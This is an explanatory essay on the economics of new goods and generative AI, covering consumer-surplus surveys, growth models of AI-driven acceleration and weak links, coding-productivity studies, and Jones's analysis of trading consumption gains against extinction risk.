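Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics with Nordhaus, was interested in goods that, unlike Hausman's cereal, don't reach the shelves. Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, compared two ways of calculating what a tariff costs the country that imposes it.

The usual way to estimate the loss from a tariff assumes that the range of goods stays the same, so people buy somewhat less of each import. The loss on each import is the area of a small triangle whose height is the tariff and whose width is the fall in sales. Sales fall roughly in proportion to the tariff, so the total loss grows with the square of the tariff rate. A 10% tariff costs on the order of 1% of national income.

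Romer then added a fixed cost of bringing each good into the country, such as setting up distribution, which a seller must pay however little it sells. A tariff reduces the profits available to cover this cost, so some sellers stay out. The country then loses the whole value of their goods, not just the last few units of each. In Romer's model, the loss can reach twice the tariff rate, or 20% of national income for the same 10% tariff. He offered this upper figure as an illustration, but the gap between 1% and 20% comes entirely from counting goods that are never brought into the country.

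Romer also offered two reasons why economists had mostly ignored such goods since the French engineer Jules Dupuit described the problem in the 1840s. The first is that fixed costs are awkward to handle mathematically. Standard models leave them out, and in those models a good that nobody makes isn't worth making, so economists can ignore it. The second is philosophical. If valuable goods can be missing, then the present world is largely the result of accidents, and people resist that idea. Romer's argument favors growth through invention, since people systematically overlook benefits they have never had. But it also means that faster growth doesn't guarantee any particular benefit, because someone still has to pay to introduce it.

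### Paying people to go without

Many of the new goods of the past twenty-five years are free to use, and GDP can fall when they replace things people used to pay for. In *GDP-B* (the B is for benefits), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who used to buy a phone and a separate camera, and now buys a phone with a good camera in it for the price of the old phone. She is better off by the price of a camera, but measured GDP falls by the same amount.

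Hulten and Nakamura (2017), in *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, argue that some innovations help people get more out of each dollar, as a traffic map does for a driver, rather than helping firms produce more. Living standards can then rise faster than real GDP even if statisticians measure GDP perfectly. American growth per person slowed from 2.2% a year in 1995–2006 to 1.3% in 2010–2015, during the digital boom. Hulten and Nakamura suspect that part of the slowdown was real and part reflected benefits that GDP doesn't count.

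To measure such benefits, Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered 2,885 American Facebook users money to stay off it for a month. Each person got one offer between $1 and $1,000. The researchers promised to carry out the choices of one in every 200 participants, and checked remotely that those who took the money stayed off Facebook. Half of users would have given it up for the month for about $42. The researchers estimated a reservation price, much as Hausman had, and concluded that Facebook added 0.11 percentage points a year to growth between 2003 and 2017. A simpler method gave 0.05 points.

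These figures are less solid than the experiment behind them. Under Hausman's rule of thumb, which sets the reservation price at twice the going rate, Facebook adds about 0.01 points a year. It adds almost 0.4 when the researchers include the most extreme offers, which they thought unreliable.

A larger study, *The Digital Welfare of Nations* by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, covered ten digital goods in 13 countries with nearly 40,000 participants. It estimated that these goods are worth more than $2.5 trillion a year to their users, or nearly 6% of the countries' combined GDP. Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which owns three of the best-known such services.

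Other economists have used stock prices instead. When a listed company announces a new product, its share price moves by roughly the profit that investors expect from it. Economists can then use a model of competition to estimate from this profit how much customers gain and rivals lose. One group did this for American companies' announcements from 2002 to 2021. Different drafts of their study put the gain from each year's new products at 0.15 to 0.2% of GDP, at 0.2 to 0.4%, and at 0.9 to 2.2%. These estimates range from about a tenth of a normal year's growth to about a full year's growth. A minority of the announcements account for most of the total, which fits the other evidence on new goods, from breakfast cereals to electricity.

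### What generative AI is worth to its users

Researchers now use the same survey method to track the value of AI chatbots. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up every AI tool for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have needed $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, that is a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. Consumers worldwide paid only about $14 billion for these tools in 2025. The researchers see this gap as typical of new technology, citing a later estimate by Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 3% of the value they create.

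The total has grown quickly. Avinash Collis, one of the team, had put it at $97 billion for 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports $183 billion in its latest survey, from July 2026, a little over half a percent of American GDP. Since March, though, all the growth has come from new users, and the average value per user has fallen slightly.

Most users value chatbots at far less than the average of $124.50 a month. Half would have given up AI for a month for about $11 in March 2026. About 12% refused even $500, and they alone account for at least $60 of the average. Unlike in the Facebook experiment, nobody in this survey received money or lost access, so people could refuse $500 without giving up any real money. If many of them were making a point, the true total could be much smaller. If they really would need thousands of dollars, perhaps because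 their work depends on AI, it could be much larger, since the calculation caps each person's value at $500. The surveys also leave out any effects on people who don't use the tools, including those from AI's use in scientific research.

A more basic objection is that people may demand a lot of money to give up something that doesn't improve their lives. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, found that Americans who were paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018 became slightly happier. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average student in their study wanted $59 to leave TikTok for a month while everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, herself included, to leave. Her situation is a bit like that of Hirsch's crowd on tiptoe. Asking people one at a time what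 they would need to be paid to leave will therefore show a large surplus for a product that many of its users wish did not exist.

Chatbots probably have less of this problem than social networks, because people use them mainly to find information and get help with tasks, and the answers are just as useful to someone whose friends don't use chatbots. Even so, it would be unwise to treat $183 billion as a measure of how much better American lives have become.

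### Inventors as forecasters

Economists struggle to value new goods even after people start using them, and inventors have often done no better beforehand. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg collected examples in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). When scientists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, came up with the laser, the lab's patent lawyers at first refused to apply for a patent because light waves had never been useful in telephones. In 1966 the best transatlantic cable could carry 138 conversations at a time. The first transatlantic fiber-optic cable, which carried laser light, opened in 1988 and could handle 40,000.

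Thomas Watson Sr., the head of IBM, thought in the late 1940s that the one computer in the company's New York headquarters could handle all the world's important scientific calculations, and saw no commercial market for more. Guglielmo Marconi expected people to use radio mainly where they couldn't run wires, especially to reach ships, and did not foresee broadcasting.

Rosenberg didn't think these people were foolish. New inventions usually work badly at first, and their value depends on other inventions that don't exist yet. The laser was of little use to telephone companies until someone could make very clear glass fiber. People also tend to see an invention as a better version of something they already have. Alexander Graham Bell titled his telephone patent "Improvement in Telegraphy". The same may be happening with generative AI. In a small survey in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT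 came out, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median user would have given up generative AI for a month for 52 cents. The tools improved after that, and people also had time to find out what they were good for.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that forecasts of this kind must fail, whoever makes them. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. But nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will learn tomorrow would already know it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. Popper applied this to calculating machines as well as to people, so a very capable AI would face the same limit. It might make a discovery years before a human would, but it couldn't know the content of the discovery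 before making it.

Popper's argument leaves room for some forecasts. A person can know what a discovery will be for without knowing what it is, as Rothschild's doctors did. A total can also be predictable even when its parts are not. Lamps became about 3.5% more efficient a year on average between 1800 and 1992, and someone who spotted the trend early could have forecast the price of light in 1950 fairly well without imagining a fluorescent tube. Popper accepted that economists might predict certain developments under certain conditions.

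Forecasters have also expected far too much. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who ran the American Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical advances that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and judged that fewer than half had arrived in time. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, a much higher share than in other fields, because the underlying trends were steady.

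### Expecting benefits without naming them

People who believe that AI will speed up invention therefore have reasonable grounds to expect benefits that nobody has predicted. Unexpected benefits have appeared regularly enough over the last two centuries to justify this, much as an insurer can expect a certain number of house fires next year without knowing whose house will burn. A welfare estimate that includes only more of today's goods and the cures people can already name is probably too low.

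The size of the shortfall is much harder to estimate. Suppose AI led companies to bring out five times as many new products, each worth as much on average as those of 2002 to 2021. On the stock-market estimates, the yearly gain would rise from between 0.15 and 2.2% of GDP to between 0.75 and 11%. People might barely notice the low end, while the high end would exceed any growth rate that a rich country has sustained. The assumption about average value is generous, because companies may well develop their best ideas first and new products compete for people's limited time. In the GDP-B experiment, Facebook users who also had Instagram valued Facebook significantly less.

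Successes are easier to remember than failures, which makes the record of new products look better than it is. Clark and Gong (2021) write in *Why Do Some New Products Fail?* that economists who study new products have concentrated on successful ones, such as the minivan. They instead studied Vanilla Coke, which Coca-Cola launched and later withdrew. Hausman cites an estimate that about 80% of new consumer products fail, and of some 190 cereal brands launched between 1980 and 1992, only two ended up with more than 1% of the market. This matters less than it might seem for the argument about AI, because a failed cereal costs its maker money but does shoppers little harm. If a few big successes produce most of the gains, the many failures don't reduce the total by much.

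Harms are a more serious matter, because the reasons to expect unforeseen benefits are also reasons to expect unforeseen harms. In the late 1920s, chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. They could not have known that the new gases would damage the ozone layer, which scientists worked out only in 1974. The fuels that made light so cheap also warmed the planet, and Nordhaus received his Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change.

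Optimists can reply that the benefits have clearly outweighed the harms so far because buyers keep using what helps them and drop much of what doesn't, and governments ban some of the rest, as they did with chlorofluorocarbons from 1987. That is a good reply for harms that build up slowly and can be undone, but not for a harm that strikes everyone at once and can't be reversed. We can't judge the risk of that kind of harm from the historical record, because nobody would survive to record it. Many of the people who expect the most from AI also worry about such harms, so for them past benefits can't settle whether AI is worth the risk.

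Unforeseen benefits are also a weak argument for developing AI as fast as possible, because a slower path would bring most of them too, only later. Some people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI could have cured, but cures for known diseases are benefits that people can already foresee and weigh.

Finally, the new goods of the next two centuries may be worth less than those of the last two, however clever the inventors are. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the great inventions of the century after 1870, such as electric light and running water, met basic needs in a way that can happen only once.

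The record can also lead people to expect too little. Nordhaus said in a radio story carried by WFDD that lighting improved very modestly from Babylonian times until around 1800, and then the pace changed enormously. Someone in 1800 who judged by the previous three thousand years would have expected almost no improvement over the next two hundred. People who expect AI to bring new goods much faster than before are predicting a similar acceleration, and they can't judge from the two centuries of steady progress since 1800 whether it will happen.

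## From 2017: how AI could speed up growth, and what could slow it

Economists now have formal models of how AI might cause an acceleration in growth like the one after 1800. In a 2017 working paper, published in 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of automation and studied its effects on both the production of goods and the search for new ideas. They found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both, but that a few tasks that are hard to automate might be enough to hold it back. Most later research focuses on one of these two possibilities.

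### Machines that build machines

In the standard growth model, firms need both machines and workers. If a country doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, its output rises by only about a quarter to a third, because each worker now has more machines than she can use well. Each extra machine adds less output than the last, so a country can't keep growing just by saving more to buy machines.

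Now suppose that machines can do every job, including building more machines. Workers no longer limit output, and doubling the machines doubles it:

Y = A × K

Here Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers) and A is the output that a dollar of capital yields in a year. Each year the economy saves part of its output and turns it into new machines, while some of the old ones wear out, so

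growth = saving rate × A − rate of wear

Textbooks often leave out the wear, and growth is then simply the saving rate times A.

This does not guarantee fast growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that the United States invests 20% of its output, has $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output (so A is 0.4) and loses 5% of its capital each year. Growth is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%, which is about the current growth rate of total output. Machines that build machines would let such an economy grow without more workers, but it would grow no faster than before unless A or the saving rate rose.

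A would probably go up a lot. If a $50,000 robot could do a job that now pays $50,000 a year, its A would be about 1, ignoring running costs, and an economy of such robots would grow by 15% a year at today's saving rate. More saving would also raise growth. With A at 0.4, an economy that invested 40% of its output would grow by 11% a year, although its people would consume only 60% of what it produced. Trammell and Korinek reviewed this family of models and concluded that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically.

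### AI that finds new ideas

Better technology raises A, and technology comes from ideas. As Jones explained in *AI and Economic Growth* at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, ideas differ from machines in a way that matters a great deal for growth. A computer makes one worker more productive, while a better design for a computer can make everyone more productive at once. A therefore depends on the total number of ideas, and so on the total amount of research.

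Research has become harder, though. According to the estimates Jones and Tonetti use, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Rich countries have kept up by employing more and more researchers, but they can't do that forever because their populations have almost stopped growing.

AI could remove that limit, because a country can build computers much faster than it can raise scientists. Suppose that AI does all the research, that a fixed share of output pays for it, and that ideas raise A in proportion. When output doubles, research doubles too, and the stock of ideas ends up about 26% larger (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). A therefore rises by 26%, and growth speeds up by about as much, ignoring wear. If the first doubling of output took 10 years, the next would take about 8, then 6.3, then 5. If the times kept shrinking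 this way, an unlimited number of doublings would fit within 49 years.

Economists call this a singularity. No real economy can have infinite output, so the sensible interpretation is that growth would keep speeding up until something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, stopped it.

Davidson's 2021 work for Open Philanthropy placed this loop in a longer history. For most of history, more people had more ideas, which let the land feed still more people. That loop broke when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarizes his argument that AI could restore it, with AI systems in place of people. Davidson put the chance that human-level AI would arrive in time to produce explosive growth by 2100 at above 30%, and the chance that explosive growth would follow, given such AI, at more than a third.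 Together these imply at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, pointed out that economists didn't need new theory to predict explosive growth. Standard models of research already imply that doubling every input, including research, more than doubles output. They predict steady growth only because nobody can reinvest output to make more workers. Once AI can do the work, companies can reinvest output in more AI, and the same equations produce explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this made explosive growth plausible, but that nobody could be highly confident of it, because regulation, physical bottlenecks and poor institutions might prevent it.

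Newer models estimate how much work AI would have to automate to make growth explode. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in one can speed up the others. Better software can help chip designers, for example, and better chips can help programmers. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

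The strength of each loop is still a matter of judgment. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, estimate about a 50% chance that AI improving its own software would be enough by itself to keep progress accelerating. They put the figure at 65% for AI improving chip technology and 80% for AI building more chips. But the software loop could start soonest, because new software doesn't need a factory.

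Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about automating research, which they find would speed up the transformation that comes from automated production but might not cause one by itself. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, co-wrote both that review and the paper with the six-year singularity. He also led a third study, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), for the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. Even in that study's fastest scenario, AI makes the stock of ideas in 2030 only 0.6% larger than it would otherwise have been.

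The results differ because their assumptions differ. In the Anthropic study, physical work holds research back, and new ideas don't speed up automation in turn. Korinek and colleagues say they have probably understated the effect. The six-year result requires AI to do all software research, including the experiments that need scarce computer time.

### Weak links

The main objection to predictions of explosive growth is that production takes many steps, and a few slow ones can hold back the rest. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because cold weather had stiffened some rubber seals, though nearly everything else on board worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of economic development after those seals, and Jones applies it to AI. Jones uses "weak link" to mean a task that is hard to speed up or replace and so limits output however cheap the other tasks become. Kling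 (2026), in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*, regards this as a fairly standard economist's view.

Computers are Jones's best example. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but Jones observes that nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Information technology has made up only about 3 to 4.5% of the economy's value added since the 1980s. Businesses buy far more computing than they used to, but its price has fallen so much that it takes up little more of their spending.

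The value of unlimited computing or software would depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch to something that has become cheaper. If σ is one half and the price of software falls by 10% relative to everything else, firms use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on software than before. If σ is above 1, they spend more.

Take an economy with two inputs, software S and everything else N. For σ = 1/2 the standard production formula is

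1/Y = a/S + b/N

where a and b are constants that show how much each input matters. In a competitive market each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. For software this comes to aY²/S² per unit, so its share of GDP is

s = (aY²/S² × S) / Y = aY/S

Rearranging gives a/S = s/Y. Put that into the first formula and it follows that b/N = (1 − s)/Y. Now let S grow without limit. The term a/S vanishes and only b/N remains:

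new Y = N/b = Y / (1 − s)

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, making the economy about 2% richer. For other values of σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti raise 1/(1 − s) to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table gives the factor by which output rises.

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.007 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
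| All cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all tasks | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

With σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, AI that did all of today's cognitive work instantly and at no cost would make the country 19% richer. Spread over ten years, that would add less than 2 percentage points a year to growth, after which the boost to growth would end.

This calculation holds the amount of work done on other tasks fixed. But if AI did all the cognitive work, the people and equipment that now do it could move to other tasks. If they all moved and were as productive as the people already there, the power in the formula would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ), and the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 78% instead of 19%. Most office workers would not make good electricians straight away, so the true gain would probably be between the two.

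The effect on output also depends heavily on σ. At σ = 1 the limit disappears, and making even one task free would make output infinite. Korinek and colleagues, who use 0.5, note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. A value below 1 seems much more likely for the whole economy, because some tasks are hard to do without. But depending on how far below 1 it is, free cognitive work could add a fifth to output or more than triple it.

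### When machines take over the weak links

Jones and Tonetti think automation has mattered a lot. They estimate that if American firms had automated nothing new after 1950, while the machines they already had went on improving, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. Total factor productivity growth is the growth in output that extra labor and capital can't explain.

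Jones and Tonetti attribute past growth to moving one task after another from workers to machines, which improve much faster. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. Firms switch to machines at the point where the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing, and the gain comes later as the machines keep improving.

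To measure the pace of automation, they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and when machines took them over. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

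They then build a model of the future in which ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, including research, and the extra output pays for more ideas. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private business sector since 1950. In the other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, all machines improve as fast as computers have.

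Jones's slides from May 2026 have the latest numbers, which are somewhat higher than those in the March draft of the paper. If AI continues past trends, growth rises slowly from 2% to 3% late in this century, and income per person in 2060 is only about 15% above its old trend. If all machines improve like computers, growth reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Income per person is then 3.2 times its old trend in 2040 and 23.5 times in 2050, and it becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task still requires people.

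The paths diverge because of a number Jones and Tonetti call Φ. An extra 1% of output allows more research and machines, which in time raise output per person by a further Φ%. If Φ is below 1, each round of gains is smaller than the one before and growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, each round is bigger and growth explodes. In the March draft, Φ is 0.95 for the private business sector and 2.06 for the computer industry. Even 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19% a year, though the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate. At 0.90 the long-run rate would be only 9%, so neither growth rate deserves much weight.

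Weak links mainly affect when a singularity happens. With Φ at 2.06, initial growth of 4.2% and no weak links, an economy would reach a singularity in about 23 years. In the full simulation it takes about 40 years, because people still do some of the work and improve slowly.

If people never stop doing some of the work, growth eventually falls. Jones and Tonetti suggest tasks that people may go on doing for decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. If 5% of tasks stayed with people forever and everything else became free, output would rise to 3.6 times its starting level at σ = 0.3. After that, it could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5%, which they put at about 0.5% a year, so almost complete automation would eventually bring slower growth than the country has now. But in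 the simulation that continues past trends, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks stay with people forever.

### Will automation come sooner?

Critics accept much of this reasoning but disagree about the speed. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, agrees with much of a talk by Jones. But it predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case, because it expects machines to take over work earlier than Jones does.

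That fastest case starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, far above any rate the United States has sustained since then, so the simulated economy grew faster than the real one from the start. A critic can fairly reply that the real acceleration will start later and then be steeper.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes several parts of Jones and Tonetti's model. It has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where they would earn the most. It doesn't treat ideas about AI separately, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. It also leaves out digital workers, which companies could add by investing more. Jones and Tonetti base the rate at which research produces ideas on the past, and Coey doubts that this rate would stay the same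 once AI was helping scientists search and combine earlier work.

Some of these points are stronger than others. Companies have always had reason to work hardest on their bottlenecks, so the measured speed of past automation already reflects that effort. The model also allows for machines that are good at a task, and a digital worker is mathematically much like one. The doubt about research is more serious, because nobody can estimate from data since 1950 how productive research would be if AI did most of it, and a modest change in that productivity could turn steady growth into explosive growth.

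### Forecasts for the next few years

The best-known low forecast is Daron Acemoglu's. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies the share of work that AI would take on by how much cheaper it would make that work. Based on studies of the tools then available, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks and that using it would pay off within ten years for about 23% of those, or 4.6% of the economy. With savings of about 15% on that work, productivity would rise by 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points a year instead.

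Acemoglu's method is still in use, but his inputs date from the first wave of chatbots. Korinek and colleagues apply a similar formula to the years up to 2030:

productivity gain ≈ labor's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × how often people use it for them × gain each time

In their middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises more, to 8.3% above its path without AI, because firms also build more data centers and other capital. In their extreme scenario AI affects half of all tasks, people use it for 60% of that work, and it more than doubles productivity when they do. GDP then ends up 32% higher, and growth reaches 15.4% a year. That is faster than in the "Moore's Law Everywhere" simulation ten years later, even though Jones co-authored both.

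The 15.4% growth comes from AI spreading through cognitive work in a few years, and it would fade once that spread was over, unless robots then took on physical work. It also requires a lot of new capital quickly. If investment responded more slowly, the gain in GDP would be 21% instead of 32%, and if capital were available without limit at today's rate of return, it would be 43%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In their August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults, the median set of answers implied growth of about 5.3% in 2030, close to the middle scenario.

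Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects much faster growth. O'Neill and colleagues, who compare published forecasts, quote his view that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the dangers of AI, who expects growth to stay around 5% until AI suddenly kills everyone. Growth models leave out that possibility, and Jones thinks weak links may make it worse. Weak links slow down the benefits of AI, but someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

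| Forecast | Growth |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Under 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth for ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.7 points a year of extra productivity growth for ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, three scenarios | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in 2030 |
| Jones, past trends continue | Up to 3% late in this century |
| Jones, all machines improve like computers | 7.3% in 2030, 13% in 2040 |
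| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 30% or more by about 2030 |

### What AI has done to programmers' output

Programming is a good place to look for weak links, because AI tools for it have advanced quickly. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognize AI-written code in more than 30 million changes by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. By the end of 2024, AI had raised programmers' output by only 3.6%, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Experienced programmers got all of the gain, although beginners used AI for more of their code.

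Later tools raised coding activity far more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who did not. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that write code in conversation brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports that the developers started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases for users.

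From these gaps, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, a little below the value that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. As a rough calculation, if 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases, the weak-link formula implies that even unlimited coding would produce only about 1.33 times as many. These developers would already have nearly all the gains possible from faster coding alone, and any further gain would have to come from speeding up the other steps, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it.

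This is the best direct evidence so far that weak links matter, but it comes from companies that had only recently got the tools. AI may take on more of the reviewing and testing, and firms may reorganize around it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites work by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson on why measured productivity lags behind a major new technology. Firms first spend money and effort changing how they work, which the statistics mostly miss, and the measured gains come later. The elasticity of 0.25 in 2026 may therefore change by 2036.

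Demand may be a harder limit. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use, despite all the extra code. Better AI could fix this if the problem is that the new apps were poor. But if people have no more time for apps, the gains from cheaper programming will have to come from better software or from software that businesses use to make other things.

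## 2023: a model in which even unlimited consumption adds little

Jones's 2023 working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma* in *American Economic Review: Insights*, estimates how much people in a rich country would gain if the fastest of these forecasts came true and growth never slowed. Advanced AI might raise growth enormously and might also kill everyone, so Jones asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the growth. To answer, he had to measure extra consumption and extra life on one scale, which makes his paper the most exact version of the claim that rich people have little to gain from consuming more.

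### What a year of life is worth

Extra pay for dangerous jobs shows how much money people want in return for a small risk of death. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Ten thousand such workers get $10 million between them for an average of one extra death, which values a life at $10 million. Estimates for the United States are around that figure for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 for each year of life. Average consumption is $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

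Jones writes this ratio as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Dividing the utility of a year, u(c), by the utility of one more dollar, u′(c), gives the number of extra dollars that would be worth as much as the whole year. Dividing again by c gives v, the year's value in years of consumption. If every dollar were as useful as the last, v would be 1. It is about 6 because the first dollars a person spends, on food and shelter, are worth far more to her than the last ones, and the year's value is measured in dollars worth as much as the last one.

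Putting the CRRA formula into this ratio gives

v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) when γ is above 1

v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Now measure consumption in units of today's American average, so that c = 1 today. The first line becomes ū − 1/(γ−1) = 6, which fixes the constant ū for any γ. If γ = 2, ū is 7 and the utility of a year is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

In the model, a year of life at today's consumption gives 6 units of utility. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, and a tenfold rise takes it to 6.9. It can never exceed 7, so unlimited consumption adds only a sixth to the utility of a year. A person with 40 years left at today's standard of living can expect 240 units. At 7 units a year, she would reach the same total in a little over 34 years, so the most she would give up for unlimited consumption is a seventh of her remaining life, or just under six years.

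| γ | Utility of a year | Consumption doubles | Consumption rises tenfold | Ceiling | Most gained from unlimited consumption | Largest share of remaining years worth giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 6.69 | 8.30 | none | no limit | almost all |
| 1.5 | 8 − 2/√c | 6.59 | 7.37 | 8 | 33% | 1/4 |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6.50 | 6.90 | 7 | 17% | 1/7 |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.38 | 6.495 | 6.5 | 8% | 1/13 |

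With γ = 2, the first doubling of consumption provides half of the benefit that growth could ever provide, and a tenfold rise provides nine tenths. In slides from July 2025, Jones writes that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV, and that people with high living standards are short of years in which to enjoy them. With γ = 1, the benefit has no ceiling but still grows slowly. Consumption a million times today's would make a year of life a little over three times as good.

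The figure of 6 for v is an estimate. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) also values a life at $10 million but uses consumption of $56,000, the American figure for 2023. This gives a v of about 4.5, and with γ = 2 unlimited consumption then adds 22% instead of 17%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth giving up $100,000 of consumption per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In about two thirds of the paper's simulations, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk from AI, even counting only the people now alive.

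### Using risk to measure a benefit

Giving up years of life and accepting a chance of immediate death are two ways to pay the same price. Someone who would give up a seventh of her remaining years for the ceiling should also accept a one-in-seven chance of dying now, since six sevenths of 7 is 6. Toby Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, an essay from 2024, states the general rule. If a technology would make every future year k times as good, the gamble is worth taking as long as the chance of survival is at least

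s = 1/k

Ord, a philosopher who works on risks to humanity's future, remarks that calling a life twice as good arguably just means that a person would accept up to a 50% risk of death to get it. The highest risk a person would accept therefore implies a gain in welfare. A maximum of 50% corresponds to a gain of 100%, and a maximum of 5% to a gain of a little over 5%.

He also shows why this measure is useful to people who disagree about the future. Economists often give benefits less weight the later they come, at a rate of perhaps 1% a year, and most philosophers think this is unfair to later generations. But if the technology scales up every year by the same factor, discounting shrinks the potential gains and losses in the same proportion and cancels out, as does the size of the future population.

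A cutoff measures how much a benefit is worth, which doesn't tell us how much risk to accept for it. Ord compares it to a bottle of water, which might be worth a million dollars to someone dying of thirst, though she would be foolish to pay that if a shop next door sold water for a dollar. If slower, more careful work could produce the same AI at a lower risk, a planner should prefer it even if the faster route's risk is below the cutoff. Jones also insists that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations, according to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow.

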